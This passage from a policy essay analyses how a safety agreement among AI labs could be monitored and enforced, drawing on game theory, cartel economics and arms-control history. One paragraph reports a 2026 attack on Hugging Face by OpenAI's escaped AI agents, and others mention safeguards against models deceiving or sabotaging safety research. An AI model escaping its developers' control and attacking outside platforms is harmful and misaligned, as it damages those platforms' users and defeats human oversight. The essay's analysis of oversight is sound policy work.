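A statute could remove this trade-off. If the law required labs to stop at specified capability thresholds, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. A statute could also give monitors powers that no contract can, such as compelling evidence from chipmakers and utilities.

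### Labs outside the agreement

An American statute or exemption would not remove the legal risk in other countries. Alaga and Schuett note that some experts also see a risk under European competition law, so labs operating in Europe might need separate clearance there. Foreign labs that never joined the agreement could also continue development. By the earlier estimate, a leading Chinese company might catch up in about six months if only American labs stopped.

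A lab that hasn't joined can't defect, but its progress limits how long the members will hold back. Members could monitor it through chip sales, satellite images and released models, since it probably wouldn't admit inspectors. They could also agree in advance to loosen their limits if an outsider came within a set distance of the frontier. The rule would need a neutral evaluator to measure the gap, because any member that wanted to race would have a reason to exaggerate the outsider's progress. It would also have to cover subsidiaries and contractors, or a member could pay a foreign lab to do the forbidden work.

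Bringing in foreign labs would probably require their governments' involvement. Chinese companies have little reason to trust an evaluator that the American government could pressure, and American companies would have the same concern about one that the Chinese government could pressure. Harack and colleagues' jointly inspected data centre is meant to address this mistrust, but it doesn't exist yet. The nearest thing so far is the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Either side could use the hotline to give a warning or ask about a suspected breach, but it wouldn't give them access to each other's labs.

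## False alarms and disputed accusations

Monitors who combine many methods will eventually suspect a lab that has done nothing wrong. In other cases, both sides will accept the facts but disagree about whether the lab broke a rule. An agreement needs a way to handle both problems without collapsing.

### How much one alarm proves

Suppose 5% of labs cheat, and a test catches 80% of cheating labs but wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 labs, 50 cheat and the test flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 honest labs. Only 40 of the 135 flagged labs, or about 30%, cheat.

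Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm if the lab cheats ÷ chance of an alarm if it is honest)

The odds that the lab is cheating start at 1 to 19, or 5%. An alarm is eight times as likely from a cheating lab as from an honest one, so the odds rise to 8 to 19, or about 30%. If a second test with the same error rates also flags the lab, and the two tests' errors are independent, the odds rise to 64 to 19, or about 77%.

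Independence between tests matters as much for false alarms as for missed breaches. An honest lab that starts an unusually large but permitted experiment might set off both a power meter and a network tap. If the second test wrongly flagged half of the honest labs that the first had flagged, there would be only a 40% chance that a lab flagged by both was cheating.

An agreement must also decide how many alarms justify an accusation. The table assumes independent tests with the error rates above.

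| Rule for accusing a lab | Cheats caught | Honest labs accused | Chance that an accused lab cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two tests flags it | 96% | 19% | 21% |
| A single test flags it | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Both of two tests flag it | 64% | 1% | 77% |
| All three of three tests flag it | 51% | 0.1% | 96% |

A stricter rule for accusing labs leads to fewer false accusations but more missed breaches. The best rule depends on how much harm each mistake does. If a missed breach does harm M and a false accusation does harm A, accusing is worthwhile once the probability of a breach exceeds A/(A + M). This threshold is 20% if a missed breach is four times as bad as a false accusation, and 50% if the two are equally bad. One alarm is enough evidence to accuse in the first case but not in the second.

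Two honest people can also read the same alarm differently because they started with different suspicions. A rival who thought there was a 20% chance that the lab was cheating should raise that estimate to 67% after the alarm, while someone who started at 1% should raise it to about 7%. More evidence might bring their estimates closer, but further argument about the alarm won't.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives figures for a real monitor that resembles the single test. The monitor looks for requests that could help with serious hacking. On a deliberately difficult set of prompts, it caught 77.8% of the dangerous ones, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were dangerous. OpenAI chose this balance knowing that it would sometimes block harmless work. It also warns that many false positives can delay the discovery of real attackers. A false accusation would be much more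 serious than a blocked prompt, because it could end a safety agreement.

### Why an agreement may have to punish the innocent

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows why a cartel can't always forgive an alarm when the evidence is weak. In its model, each firm secretly chooses how much to produce and sees only the market price. A low price may mean that another firm has overproduced, or that demand has fallen. The firms keep to the cartel's output while the price stays above a trigger level. When it drops below that level, they all compete openly for a fixed period and then return to the cartel's output.

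The firms know that no one cheats in equilibrium, so they can tell that every low price comes from weak demand. They must hold the price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, overproducing would go unpunished and every firm would do it.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier example, in which a lab earns 3 a month under mutual restraint, 5 while it cheats and 1 in an open race. Suppose one test a month raises an alarm with probability h = 80% if a lab is cheating and f = 10% if none is, and each alarm sets off a period of open racing. One month of racing deters neither the patient lab nor the impatient one, but two months deter both. Even if nobody cheats, a false alarm comes after ten months of restraint on average, so the labs spend about two months in every twelve racing.

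If d is the payoff from cheating and c the payoff from restraint, the average monthly cost to each lab of punishment just severe enough to deter is:

f(d − c)/(h − f)

With these numbers, the loss is 0.29 a month, nearly a tenth of the payoff from restraint. If the labs race only when two independent tests raise an alarm in the same month, h falls to 64%, f falls to 1%, and the loss falls to 0.03. False alarms then interrupt restraint about once in 100 months, and two months of racing are still enough to deter both labs from defecting. Better evidence therefore makes an agreement fairer and reduces the loss from false alarms.

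AI labs have a stronger reason than cartels to avoid this kind of punishment, because firms can raise their prices again after a price war, but labs can't undo two months of progress.

Labs could instead use fines, an option Green and Porter's firms lacked because a low market price doesn't reveal who overproduced. Most alarms in an AI agreement would point to one lab, which could pay a fine to the others. In the example, a fine of about 3.2 for each alarm would deter even the impatient lab. Honest labs would sometimes pay fines and sometimes receive them. However, each lab would then profit from alarms about its rivals.

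### Experiments with noisy cooperation

To test how people handle such mistakes, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012). In each round, a player could give up some money so that their partner gained a larger amount. In the main treatments, a computer reversed one choice in eight. Players saw their partner's resulting move but couldn't tell whether the computer had changed it. After each round, the game had a seven in eight chance of continuing.

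Players cooperated in about a third of rounds when the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, and in about 60% when it was 2.5 or 4 times the cost. With half as many errors, or none, cooperation at the highest benefit rose to about 80%.

When players could gain from cooperating, the successful ones tended to ignore a first defection, and many tried to restore cooperation after retaliating. Strict retaliation does badly when errors occur. If two players copy each other's last move, a single error sets off repeated retaliation, and in the long run they defect half the time, even if errors are rare.

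In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) kept the payoffs the same and changed only what players could see. Some players saw each other's past moves exactly, some shared the same noisy signal, and others each received a private noisy signal. Players sustained cooperation in all three settings, but were more lenient when the signals were noisy. The private setting most resembles that of labs that each collect their own evidence about the others.

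Leniency in an AI agreement can delay the detection of cheating. In the monthly example, suppose the labs respond only to two alarms in a row from the same test. False alarms then trigger a response every 110 months on average instead of every ten, but the average time to expose a lab that cheats continuously rises from 1.25 months to 2.8. A lab could also cheat for one month, stop when the first alarm came, and start again later.

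The experiments involved small stakes, and the players knew the error rates, whereas nobody knows the false-alarm rate of a working AI agreement. Members could measure it before any dispute by running the tests on labs that had volunteered full access. Daley proposes something similar for governments and points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the nuclear test-ban treaty. He accepts that AI would need much shorter cycles.

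### Four disputed accusations between states

Governments have often had to judge an accusation before the facts were clear. In two of the four cases below, later events settled the main question.

| Case | What observers had | The accusation | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vela flash, 1979 | A US satellite recorded a double flash over the southern ocean, the usual light pattern of a nuclear explosion | Some intelligence analysts suspected a secret test, probably by Israel or South Africa | No government has admitted a test, and the cause is still officially unresolved |
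| "Yellow rain", 1981 | Refugees from Laos and Cambodia described toxic attacks, and a few samples seemed to contain fungal poisons | The United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons | Scientists found that the yellow spots were mostly bee droppings, but Washington did not withdraw the charge |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983 | US satellites photographed a huge radar under construction deep inside Siberia | The United States said it broke a treaty that allowed early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward | The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar |
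| Iraq, 2002–2003 | Iraq's records of destroyed weapons had gaps, and informants described secret programmes | The United States and Britain said Iraq had chemical and biological weapons | Investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion and concluded that Iraq had destroyed them in 1991 |

The Krasnoyarsk charge was the easiest to prove because the radar stayed where it was and the treaty's rule was fairly clear. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but satellites could keep photographing it. Even so, Moscow took six years to admit the violation. An undeclared data centre would be the nearest equivalent for an AI lab.

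The Vela flash lasted less than a second and left analysts with one ambiguous recording. Vela satellites had detected dozens of nuclear tests, which made a real explosion plausible. But a White House panel noticed that this satellite's two light sensors disagreed in an unusual way, and thought it more likely that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite. De Geer and Wright argued in 2018 that underwater sound recordings and fallout in Australian sheep were evidence of a nuclear test. A brief burst of suspicious activity on a lab's chips could cause a similar dispute unless the lab had to keep records that inspectors could examine afterwards.

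In the yellow rain case, investigators lacked good access to the sites of the alleged attacks, and other laboratories mostly failed to find the toxins. Analysts also needed to know the false-alarm rate, meaning how often the same spots appeared where nobody had reported an attack, but the US government made its accusation before anyone had measured it.

Iraq's government had destroyed weapons without keeping adequate proof and had obstructed earlier inspectors, so many officials read the gaps in its records as concealment. UN inspectors who returned in late 2002 had found no active weapons programmes when the invasion began. A lab with careless records could likewise be unable to prove that it had scrapped a set of missing chips.

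### A dispute about what a promise meant

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, accused OpenAI of violating its own published safety framework, and therefore California's SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes both sides of the case.

The model was the first that OpenAI had classified as a high cybersecurity risk. According to the Midas Project, the company's framework then required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a high-risk model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for a long time. It believed that this model lacked that ability.

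The system card partly supports that reply, since OpenAI states the narrower meaning there and promises to make it explicit in future versions. But OpenAI also acknowledges that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It had classified the model as high-risk for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of risk, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy.

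The critics disputed both parts of the defence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

Hardly any of this dispute was about hidden facts, since OpenAI had published the classification, its interpretation and the limits of its tests. Better monitoring would not have settled it, just as more data might not have settled whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold that METR thought it had plausibly crossed. The parties needed someone with the authority to interpret the rule. The critics seem to have the stronger argument about caution, but a court could reasonably read the wording either way.

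No regulator or court appears to have ruled on the allegation by early December. Nolan reports that the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Only that office can seek these penalties, since the law gives private parties no right to sue over noncompliance, according to the National Law Review. A rival lab that believed the accusation could therefore do little except complain. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version of the disputed framework by August.

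The Midas Project made a simpler accusation in September. In May, OpenAI had published a second framework, in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the documents for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and that its older framework remained the foundation of its approach. Anyone can check that the tiers are missing, although lawyers might still argue about when OpenAI had to publish them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than half of the roughly $2.6 million that Anthropic spent on computing each hour in the second quarter of 2026.

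California has been tougher over a separate matter, the July attack by OpenAI's escaped agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Seven weeks later it sued. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, and accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. CyberScoop had asked the company for comment for its article *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). These are one side's allegations, but if they are true,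 even a state with subpoena powers can spend months trying to establish the basic facts. An agreement among labs would have to set out in advance which records a suspected member must produce, and by when.

### From private question to response

The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to discuss such questions. Its members met at least twice a year in Geneva and kept their discussions private. Either side could raise suspicious activity there without publicly accusing the other.

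Asking the other side about suspected violations sometimes worked well. In 1973 the United States asked about new Soviet silos that might hold more missiles than the two sides had agreed. The Soviet side said they were launch-control centres, and later intelligence supported this. In 1975 the Americans asked about an air-defence radar that seemed to be operating during missile tests, which a treaty restricted. The Soviet side denied any breach, and the activity stopped soon afterwards. The Soviet side also raised complaints, including one about shelters that hid American silos from its satellites. The United States eventually made the shelters smaller.

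The commission had no neutral judge, no deadlines and no right to inspect, so it could not settle the Krasnoyarsk dispute. Either country could keep denying a charge indefinitely. An agreement among labs could keep the practice of raising questions privately and add all three.

The days and percentages below are only illustrative. They assume that a shared evaluator runs the procedure.

| Step | Deadline | What happens | Chance of a breach that might justify it |
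|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | Day 0 | The evaluator describes its concern and orders the lab to preserve its records | 5–10% |
| Answer | Day 7 | The lab explains, with records the evaluator can check | Same as for the query |
| Inspection on challenge | Day 21 | Inspectors visit the site, rerun jobs and question staff | About 30% |
| Neutral finding | Day 28 | A panel reports a breach, no breach or an unresolved case, and how confident it is | Any case that reaches inspection |
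| Graded response | From day 28 | Extra inspections first, then fines, then a halt to the project, and finally release of the other members from their limits | From about 50% for extra inspections to 95% for release |

Weak evidence can justify asking a lab a private question, since this does little harm if the lab is honest. Releasing all labs from their restrictions so they can race requires much stronger proof because it could destroy the agreement. Wasil and colleagues leave it to later research to design proportionate responses. Daley suggests that parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences, which could include enhanced inspection and lost market access.

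An inspection can raise or lower the estimated chance that a lab is cheating. Suppose inspections find proof in 90% of real breaches and wrongly report a breach at 2% of honest labs. If one alarm has already raised the estimate for a lab to 30%, a positive finding raises it to 95%. A clean inspection lowers it to about 4%, just under the initial 5%, so it does not prove the lab innocent.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar right of challenge. Inspectors can give as little as 12 hours' notice before arriving in a country, and the government must let them into the disputed site within 108 hours of their arrival. The convention's executive council can block a request it considers frivolous, but only by a three-quarters vote. In the treaty's first 25 years, no member requested such an inspection. Governments seem to have feared the political damage from a failed accusation, or a retaliatory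 demand to inspect their own sites. Labs might be just as reluctant, which is a good reason to let the evaluator start a challenge without a member's request.

A four-week procedure would be fast enough for some breaches. The earlier deadlines allowed 60 days to confirm the evidence and stop a run, so a 90-day run had to be detected by day 30. If the procedure took 28 days and the lab then stopped immediately, detection by day 62 would be soon enough. The procedure would be too slow for a breach of a 14-day wait, because the accused would not have to answer until half the wait had passed, and the inspection would come after it had ended.

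The evaluator could order the lab to suspend the suspected job during the procedure. Leaving 100,000 H100s idle for four weeks would cost about $134 million at $2 per chip-hour. The lab could reduce the loss by using the chips for something clearly permitted, but a delay to its next model might cost far more than the idle chips. A suspension should probably require about as much evidence as an inspection, and the agreement would have to specify who pays if the lab is found innocent.

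### Interested accusers and secret sources

A rival might value that delay enough to make an accusation it doesn't believe. If a rival would accuse 90% of cheating labs but also 60% of honest ones, then by Bayes' rule its accusation raises a 5% probability of cheating to only about 7%. The evaluator should therefore give weight to any evidence the rival hands over, such as a satellite image or invoice, and very little to the accusation itself.

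Accused companies will look for a competitor behind any critic. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and the Midas Project as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, who owns a rival lab. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said it wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. It is legitimate to ask about an accuser's interests, but a small organisation facing a large company's lawyers may keep its next suspicion to itself. An agreement could require accusers to disclose their funding and commercial interests to the evaluator, which could take these into account without exposing the accusers to lawsuits.

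Labs could also limit the number of challenges each may make per year, as the United States and the Soviet Union considered doing when they negotiated yearly inspections under a nuclear test ban. A lab with only two challenges a year would hesitate to use one on a nuisance complaint. Labs could also make an accuser pay for a failed challenge, but this would discourage weak accusations from small companies more than strategic ones from rich rivals. It seems better to charge only those who knowingly submit false evidence.

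Some honest accusers can't reveal their evidence. A whistleblower on a team of 20 might be easy to identify from a single document, a cloud supplier may owe its customer confidentiality, and a government may not want to disclose how it intercepted a message. Daley proposes a panel, trusted by both sides, that would keep sensitive methods secret but publish its conclusions and their range of uncertainty.

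The panel would need to question the source as well as read a summary. Before the Iraq war, much of the case for mobile germ-weapon laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball. German intelligence controlled access to him, and the CIA could not question him until 2004. He later admitted he had invented the story. By contrast, a neutral body was able to examine documents about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. The United States gave them to the IAEA in February 2003, and in early March the agency told the Security Council that they were not authentic.

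A secret tip is often safer as a guide to where to inspect than as proof. In February 1993 the IAEA's board saw American satellite images of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea and backed the agency's demand to inspect both. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI agreement should say in advance how the panel will treat a refusal, since the lab may be protecting a legitimate secret. The agreement could let the lab offer another way to answer the question, such as a rerun of the disputed job on a sealed computer, and treat a refusal of every alternative as a breach in itself.

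The timing of an inspection can still expose an informant. If the evaluator regularly sends queries and inspectors to randomly chosen labs, it can add a suspected lab to the list without revealing that anyone has informed on it. Honest labs would have to accept more visits, but each visit would carry less stigma.

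## How the number of labs changes the deterrent

Most of the worked examples so far have had two labs. A useful agreement would need at least the four or five largest American labs, and adding Chinese developers could double that number. Each extra member leaves the others with a smaller share of the gains from restraint, which makes cheating more tempting. A larger group also produces more false alarms, but it has more people who might notice a breach.

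### A smaller share to protect

Suppose n equal labs share a prize, such as the monthly profit from frontier AI. While all of them comply, each earns 1/n of it. A lab that cheats takes the whole prize until the others catch it, and then the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything. Putting these payoffs into the earlier condition for two labs (d = 1, c = 1/n and p = 0) shows that cheating does not pay if:

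δ^L ≥ 1 − 1/n

With two labs, the right side is one half, as in the earlier example. With ten labs, it is 0.9, because a complying lab earns only a tenth of what it could take by cheating. The table lists the longest detection lag that still deters cheating.

| Labs | Cheat takes everything, δ = 0.97 | Cheat takes everything, δ = 0.9 | Cheat takes a fifth of each rival's income, δ = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
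| 2 | 23 months | 6.6 months | 59 months |
| 3 | 13 months | 3.8 months | 41 months |
| 5 | 7.3 months | 2.1 months | 27 months |
| 10 | 3.5 months | 1 month | 15 months |

The most important assumption is that the cheating lab takes all of its rivals' income. That might happen if all customers switched to the best model at once, but many have contracts and software built around one supplier. In the last column, the cheating lab takes only a fifth of each rival's income. The limits are then much longer, but they are still only a quarter as long with ten labs as with two. If cheating raised a lab's income by the same percentage in a group of any size, the number of labs would not affect the limits.

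The time available to catch a cheat also depends on how labs expect to fare after the agreement collapses. If labs still earned half their former income in an open race, five labs would have 3.9 months instead of 7.3. If they thought an open race would be worse than going out of business, they would have longer than the table shows.

Real labs are unequal, and a lab with a share s of the prize complies only if δ^L ≥ 1 − s. Suppose five labs have shares of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and δ is 0.97. To deter the largest lab, the others would have to catch it within almost 17 months, but they would have to catch the smallest within 1.7 months. They could inspect the smallest lab every month and the largest once a year, or allow small labs looser limits so that those labs have more to lose by defecting.

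A small lab may also be the least able to win the whole prize, because it has fewer chips. The most dangerous member might be a mid-sized lab with enough chips to take the lead but only a modest share to protect. Some evidence suggests that trailing competitors take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simple race in which unsafe development was faster, and those who were behind chose it more often. However, a theoretical model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts that a weak competitor, or one facing only moderately hostile rivals, will avoid a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader.

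### More false alarms and more suspects

Suppose monitors wrongly flag each honest lab with a probability of 2% a month. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year among n labs is:

1 − 0.98^(12n)

If monitors have a 2% chance each month of falsely accusing any given lab, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 52% for three labs, 77% for six and 91% for ten. To bring six labs back to 52%, the monitors would have to halve the error rate to about 1% a month. The easiest way is to demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but this misses more breaches and takes longer, and a larger group has less time to catch a lab that is cheating.

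The errors might not be independent. For example, if analysts revised their estimate of chip prices, several labs might appear to be over a compute cap at once. There would be fewer incidents than the formula gives, but each would involve several accused labs.

Having more labs also makes it harder to tell who cheated. In a two-lab agreement, an honest lab that sees clear evidence of a breach knows the other lab is responsible, but in a group of six it has five suspects. Some evidence, such as a hidden data centre with a traceable owner, identifies the cheat, but a gap in a reseller's chip sales records may not. If each of the five labs is equally likely to have the missing chips, the probability for each is 20%. Under the illustrative procedure in the previous section, that would justify a private query to all five but not an inspection of any.

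### Who pays for monitoring and punishment

When one lab pays for a satellite survey and shares the results, all the others benefit. Each lab therefore has a reason to let someone else pay, which economists call free riding. Suppose the survey costs $100 million and is worth $40 million a year to each of six labs. It would be worth $240 million a year to the six together, but no lab would buy it alone.

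Free riding can be a problem even when the survey is cheap enough for one lab to buy alone. Suppose it costs a fifth of what it is worth to each lab, and the labs decide separately whether to pay. If all n labs behave alike, each declines with a probability x that makes paying and declining equally attractive, so x^(n−1) = 0.2. The chance that nobody pays is x^n, which is 4% with two labs, 9% with three and 14% with six. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Compulsory membership fees would solve it by splitting the bill, and with six labs the $100 million survey would cost each about $17 million.

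Fees can't pay for every part of enforcement. The lab that makes an accusation may face a lawsuit, and a member that supplies the cheating lab may have to give up a large customer. SpaceX, for instance, would lose up to $15 billion a year if it cut off the chips it rents to Anthropic under their May contract. Every other member would benefit from the cut-off without losing anything, so SpaceX might reasonably ask them to share the cost. An agreement should settle in advance whether members will share such losses.

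### What extra members add

A cheat in a larger group has more rivals watching it. The earlier formula for detection by chance shows how much this could help. With the payoffs used here, the monthly chance of exposure must be at least:

(n − 1)(1 − δ)/δ

At a δ of 0.97, the required monthly chance of detection is 3.1% for two labs and 15% for six. If each rival had an independent 4% chance of exposing the cheat each month, the combined chance would be 4% with one rival and 18% with five. That would be enough to deter cheating in both groups, so the extra watchers would fully offset the greater temptation. With twenty labs, the combined chance would be 54%, slightly below the required 59%.

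But rivals would mostly have the same evidence. If all five rely on Epoch AI's estimates and the same satellite images, their combined chance of detecting a cheating lab stays close to 4%, far too low to deter cheating in a group of six. New members improve detection mainly when they have information the others lack, for example because they supply the cheating lab or have hired its former staff.

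Staff movement is probably the more useful of the two. A researcher who leaves a cheating lab has one rival member to join if the agreement covers two labs, and five if it covers six. Such moves help expose cheating only if the labs exempt reports of a breach from their confidentiality terms.

In a larger group, one lab's cheating may also do less damage. If two labs split a million H100-equivalents equally, either could finish the earlier run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 18 days, while ten labs splitting the same chips would each need 90 days. The other labs may therefore have longer to stop a weak member's breach before it creates a permanent lead. Having more labs does not help in this way if the weak member can take over the market with a better training method instead of more chips.

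### Stigler on secret price cuts

The economist George Stigler studied the same problem in price-fixing cartels, whose members can cheat by quietly offering a customer a discount. *A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) argued that such agreements fail mainly because discounts are hard to detect. A seller notices that it has lost customers, but customers also leave for ordinary reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to playing a game with a die that may be unfair. If you expect to lose 30% of rounds, losing 20 out of 50 could be bad luck, but losing 400 out of 1,000 almost certainly isn't.

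In Stigler's model, a seller becomes suspicious when it loses unusually many regular customers and one rival gains unusually many of them. Stigler set both thresholds at one standard deviation (a common measure of chance variation) above the average. He then calculated how much extra business a careful cheat could win while staying just below them.

In a market with 100 customers, each with a 90% chance of returning to its usual seller, a cheating seller with one rival could raise its sales by 4.2% without arousing suspicion. With nine rivals, it could gain 5.4% from each, or nearly 50% in total, because each rival's loss is small enough to look like chance. Stigler concluded that the incentive to cheat rises roughly in proportion to the number of rivals.

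If the nine rivals pooled their records, the cheat could gain only about 29%. Pooling therefore helps a lot, but the gain is still larger than with two sellers. Stigler noted that pooling becomes expensive as more firms join, and that one of the firms in the pool may be the cheat. Among labs, a shared evaluator would avoid the second problem if it checked each lab's data instead of accepting it.

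New customers make cheating easier to hide, since nobody knows which seller they would have chosen. This is a particular problem in AI, because a cheating lab could attribute a jump in sales to market growth. Stigler also expected agreements to be less feasible when members have no clear common policy, and gave the direction of research as an example. A limit on AI research might therefore have both vague rules and poor evidence of cheating.

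Stigler also found that cheating is harder to hide when it involves more people. If each customer who gets a discount has a 1% chance of revealing it to a rival, then with 100 such customers there is a 63% chance that a rival hears of at least one discount. He therefore expected sellers to keep their agreed prices for small buyers while secretly cutting them for a few large ones. A lab that needed 100 small suppliers for a hidden site would run a similar risk, while one large cloud contract might stay secret.

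Stigler called his evidence fairly favourable but not strong. He compared 17 industries using the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, which is 0.2 for five equal firms. Higher concentration seemed to go with higher profits only when the index was above about 0.25, or when the four largest firms had more than about 80% of output. Epoch AI's central estimates of computing power at the end of 2025 give the five leading American labs an index of 0.22, equivalent to about four and a half equal labs. Stigler's rough evidence suggests that this is slightly too many for firms to restrain themselves without help.

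### Experiments with groups of different sizes

Economists have tested the effect of group size in experiments where people act as firms. In a Cournot market, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The firms would earn the most by jointly producing as little as a monopolist would, but each could then gain by producing more. At the Nash level of output, no firm can gain by changing its own output alone. If demand is a straight line and the cost per unit is constant, two firms at this level together produce a third more than a monopolist, and five produce two-thirds more, so the larger group has more to gain from restraint.

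Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001; journal version 2004), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier Cournot experiments and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms in the same set-up. Pairs sometimes colluded by holding output below the Nash level. Groups of three tended to produce at the Nash level, and groups of four or five never colluded.

Later studies mostly support this. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* summarises several studies. Fonseca and colleagues found that firms colluded more as their number fell from six to four and from four to two. Waichman and colleagues found more collusion in pairs than in groups of three, but the difference was not statistically significant among managers. More time doesn't seem to help larger groups collude. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 rounds. Pairs gradually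 learned to collude, but no group of four did so permanently.

These results apply best to labs that try to restrain themselves without a formal agreement. In the treatments that showed the effect, neither Fonseca's groups nor Waichman's could communicate. In a basic Cournot market, a firm can punish a cheat only by producing more, which also hurts every other firm. Labs could talk, sign contracts and fine only the lab that cheated. The experiments suggest that four or more labs would need such tools, but don't show whether the tools would be enough.

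Less evidence comes from games designed to resemble an AI race. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models act as two to five competing companies. In each round, a company moved forward by 1 if it developed safely and by 1.5 if it did not. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The leader won 100 points, or shared them in a tie, but might lose everything if it had often chosen the unsafe option.

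The rules reproduce the basic effect of group size, which is that a company gains more from playing unsafe when it has more competitors. If five companies always play safe, each can expect a 20-point share of the prize. If one of them plays unsafe in just one of the nine rounds, it wins alone. Even at the highest risk setting, it has only a 10% chance of losing everything, so its expected prize rises from 20 to 90. With two companies, the same move raises the expected prize from 50 to 90.

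Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of companies, and the pattern differed from model to model. In tests, a model could recall the rules well but lose track of the game or miscalculate its payoffs. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and the findings provide very little evidence about how the companies that build such models would behave.

### Do more teams make a race more dangerous?

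*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of an AI race, examines how much safety competing teams would sacrifice to finish first. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. When μ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners on safety.

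The teams also have a level of enmity, e. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Adding teams increases the risk because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own project dangerous.

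The table applies the paper's formulas with enmity at its maximum of 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 4 | 5 teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the biggest risks, and if skill matters enough, a larger field makes it unlikely that one of them will win. With μ = 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

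*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of labs using a different model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI (AI at or above human level in a wide range of tasks) is more likely to cause a catastrophe if it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

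According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm that convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach should lead its competitors to slow down too. Verification is valuable here because competitors can't respond this way unless they can check that the commitment is real.

### When knowing a rival's progress adds risk

The bottom row of the Armstrong table is a problem for anyone who wants labs to monitor one another. When two leading teams learn that they are close, both have a strong reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. When enmity is high, teams that know only their own capability are also at least as safe as teams that know everyone's.

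Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, objected to the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, the leader is only more likely to win, and how much more likely depends on how decisive a small lead is. A lead of half a point might give a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is low and over 99% when it is high. When capabilities are public, the states can still learn that the race is close, which encourages recklessness, but they can also learn that the gap is wide, which makes both compete less. The paper found public knowledge more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive.

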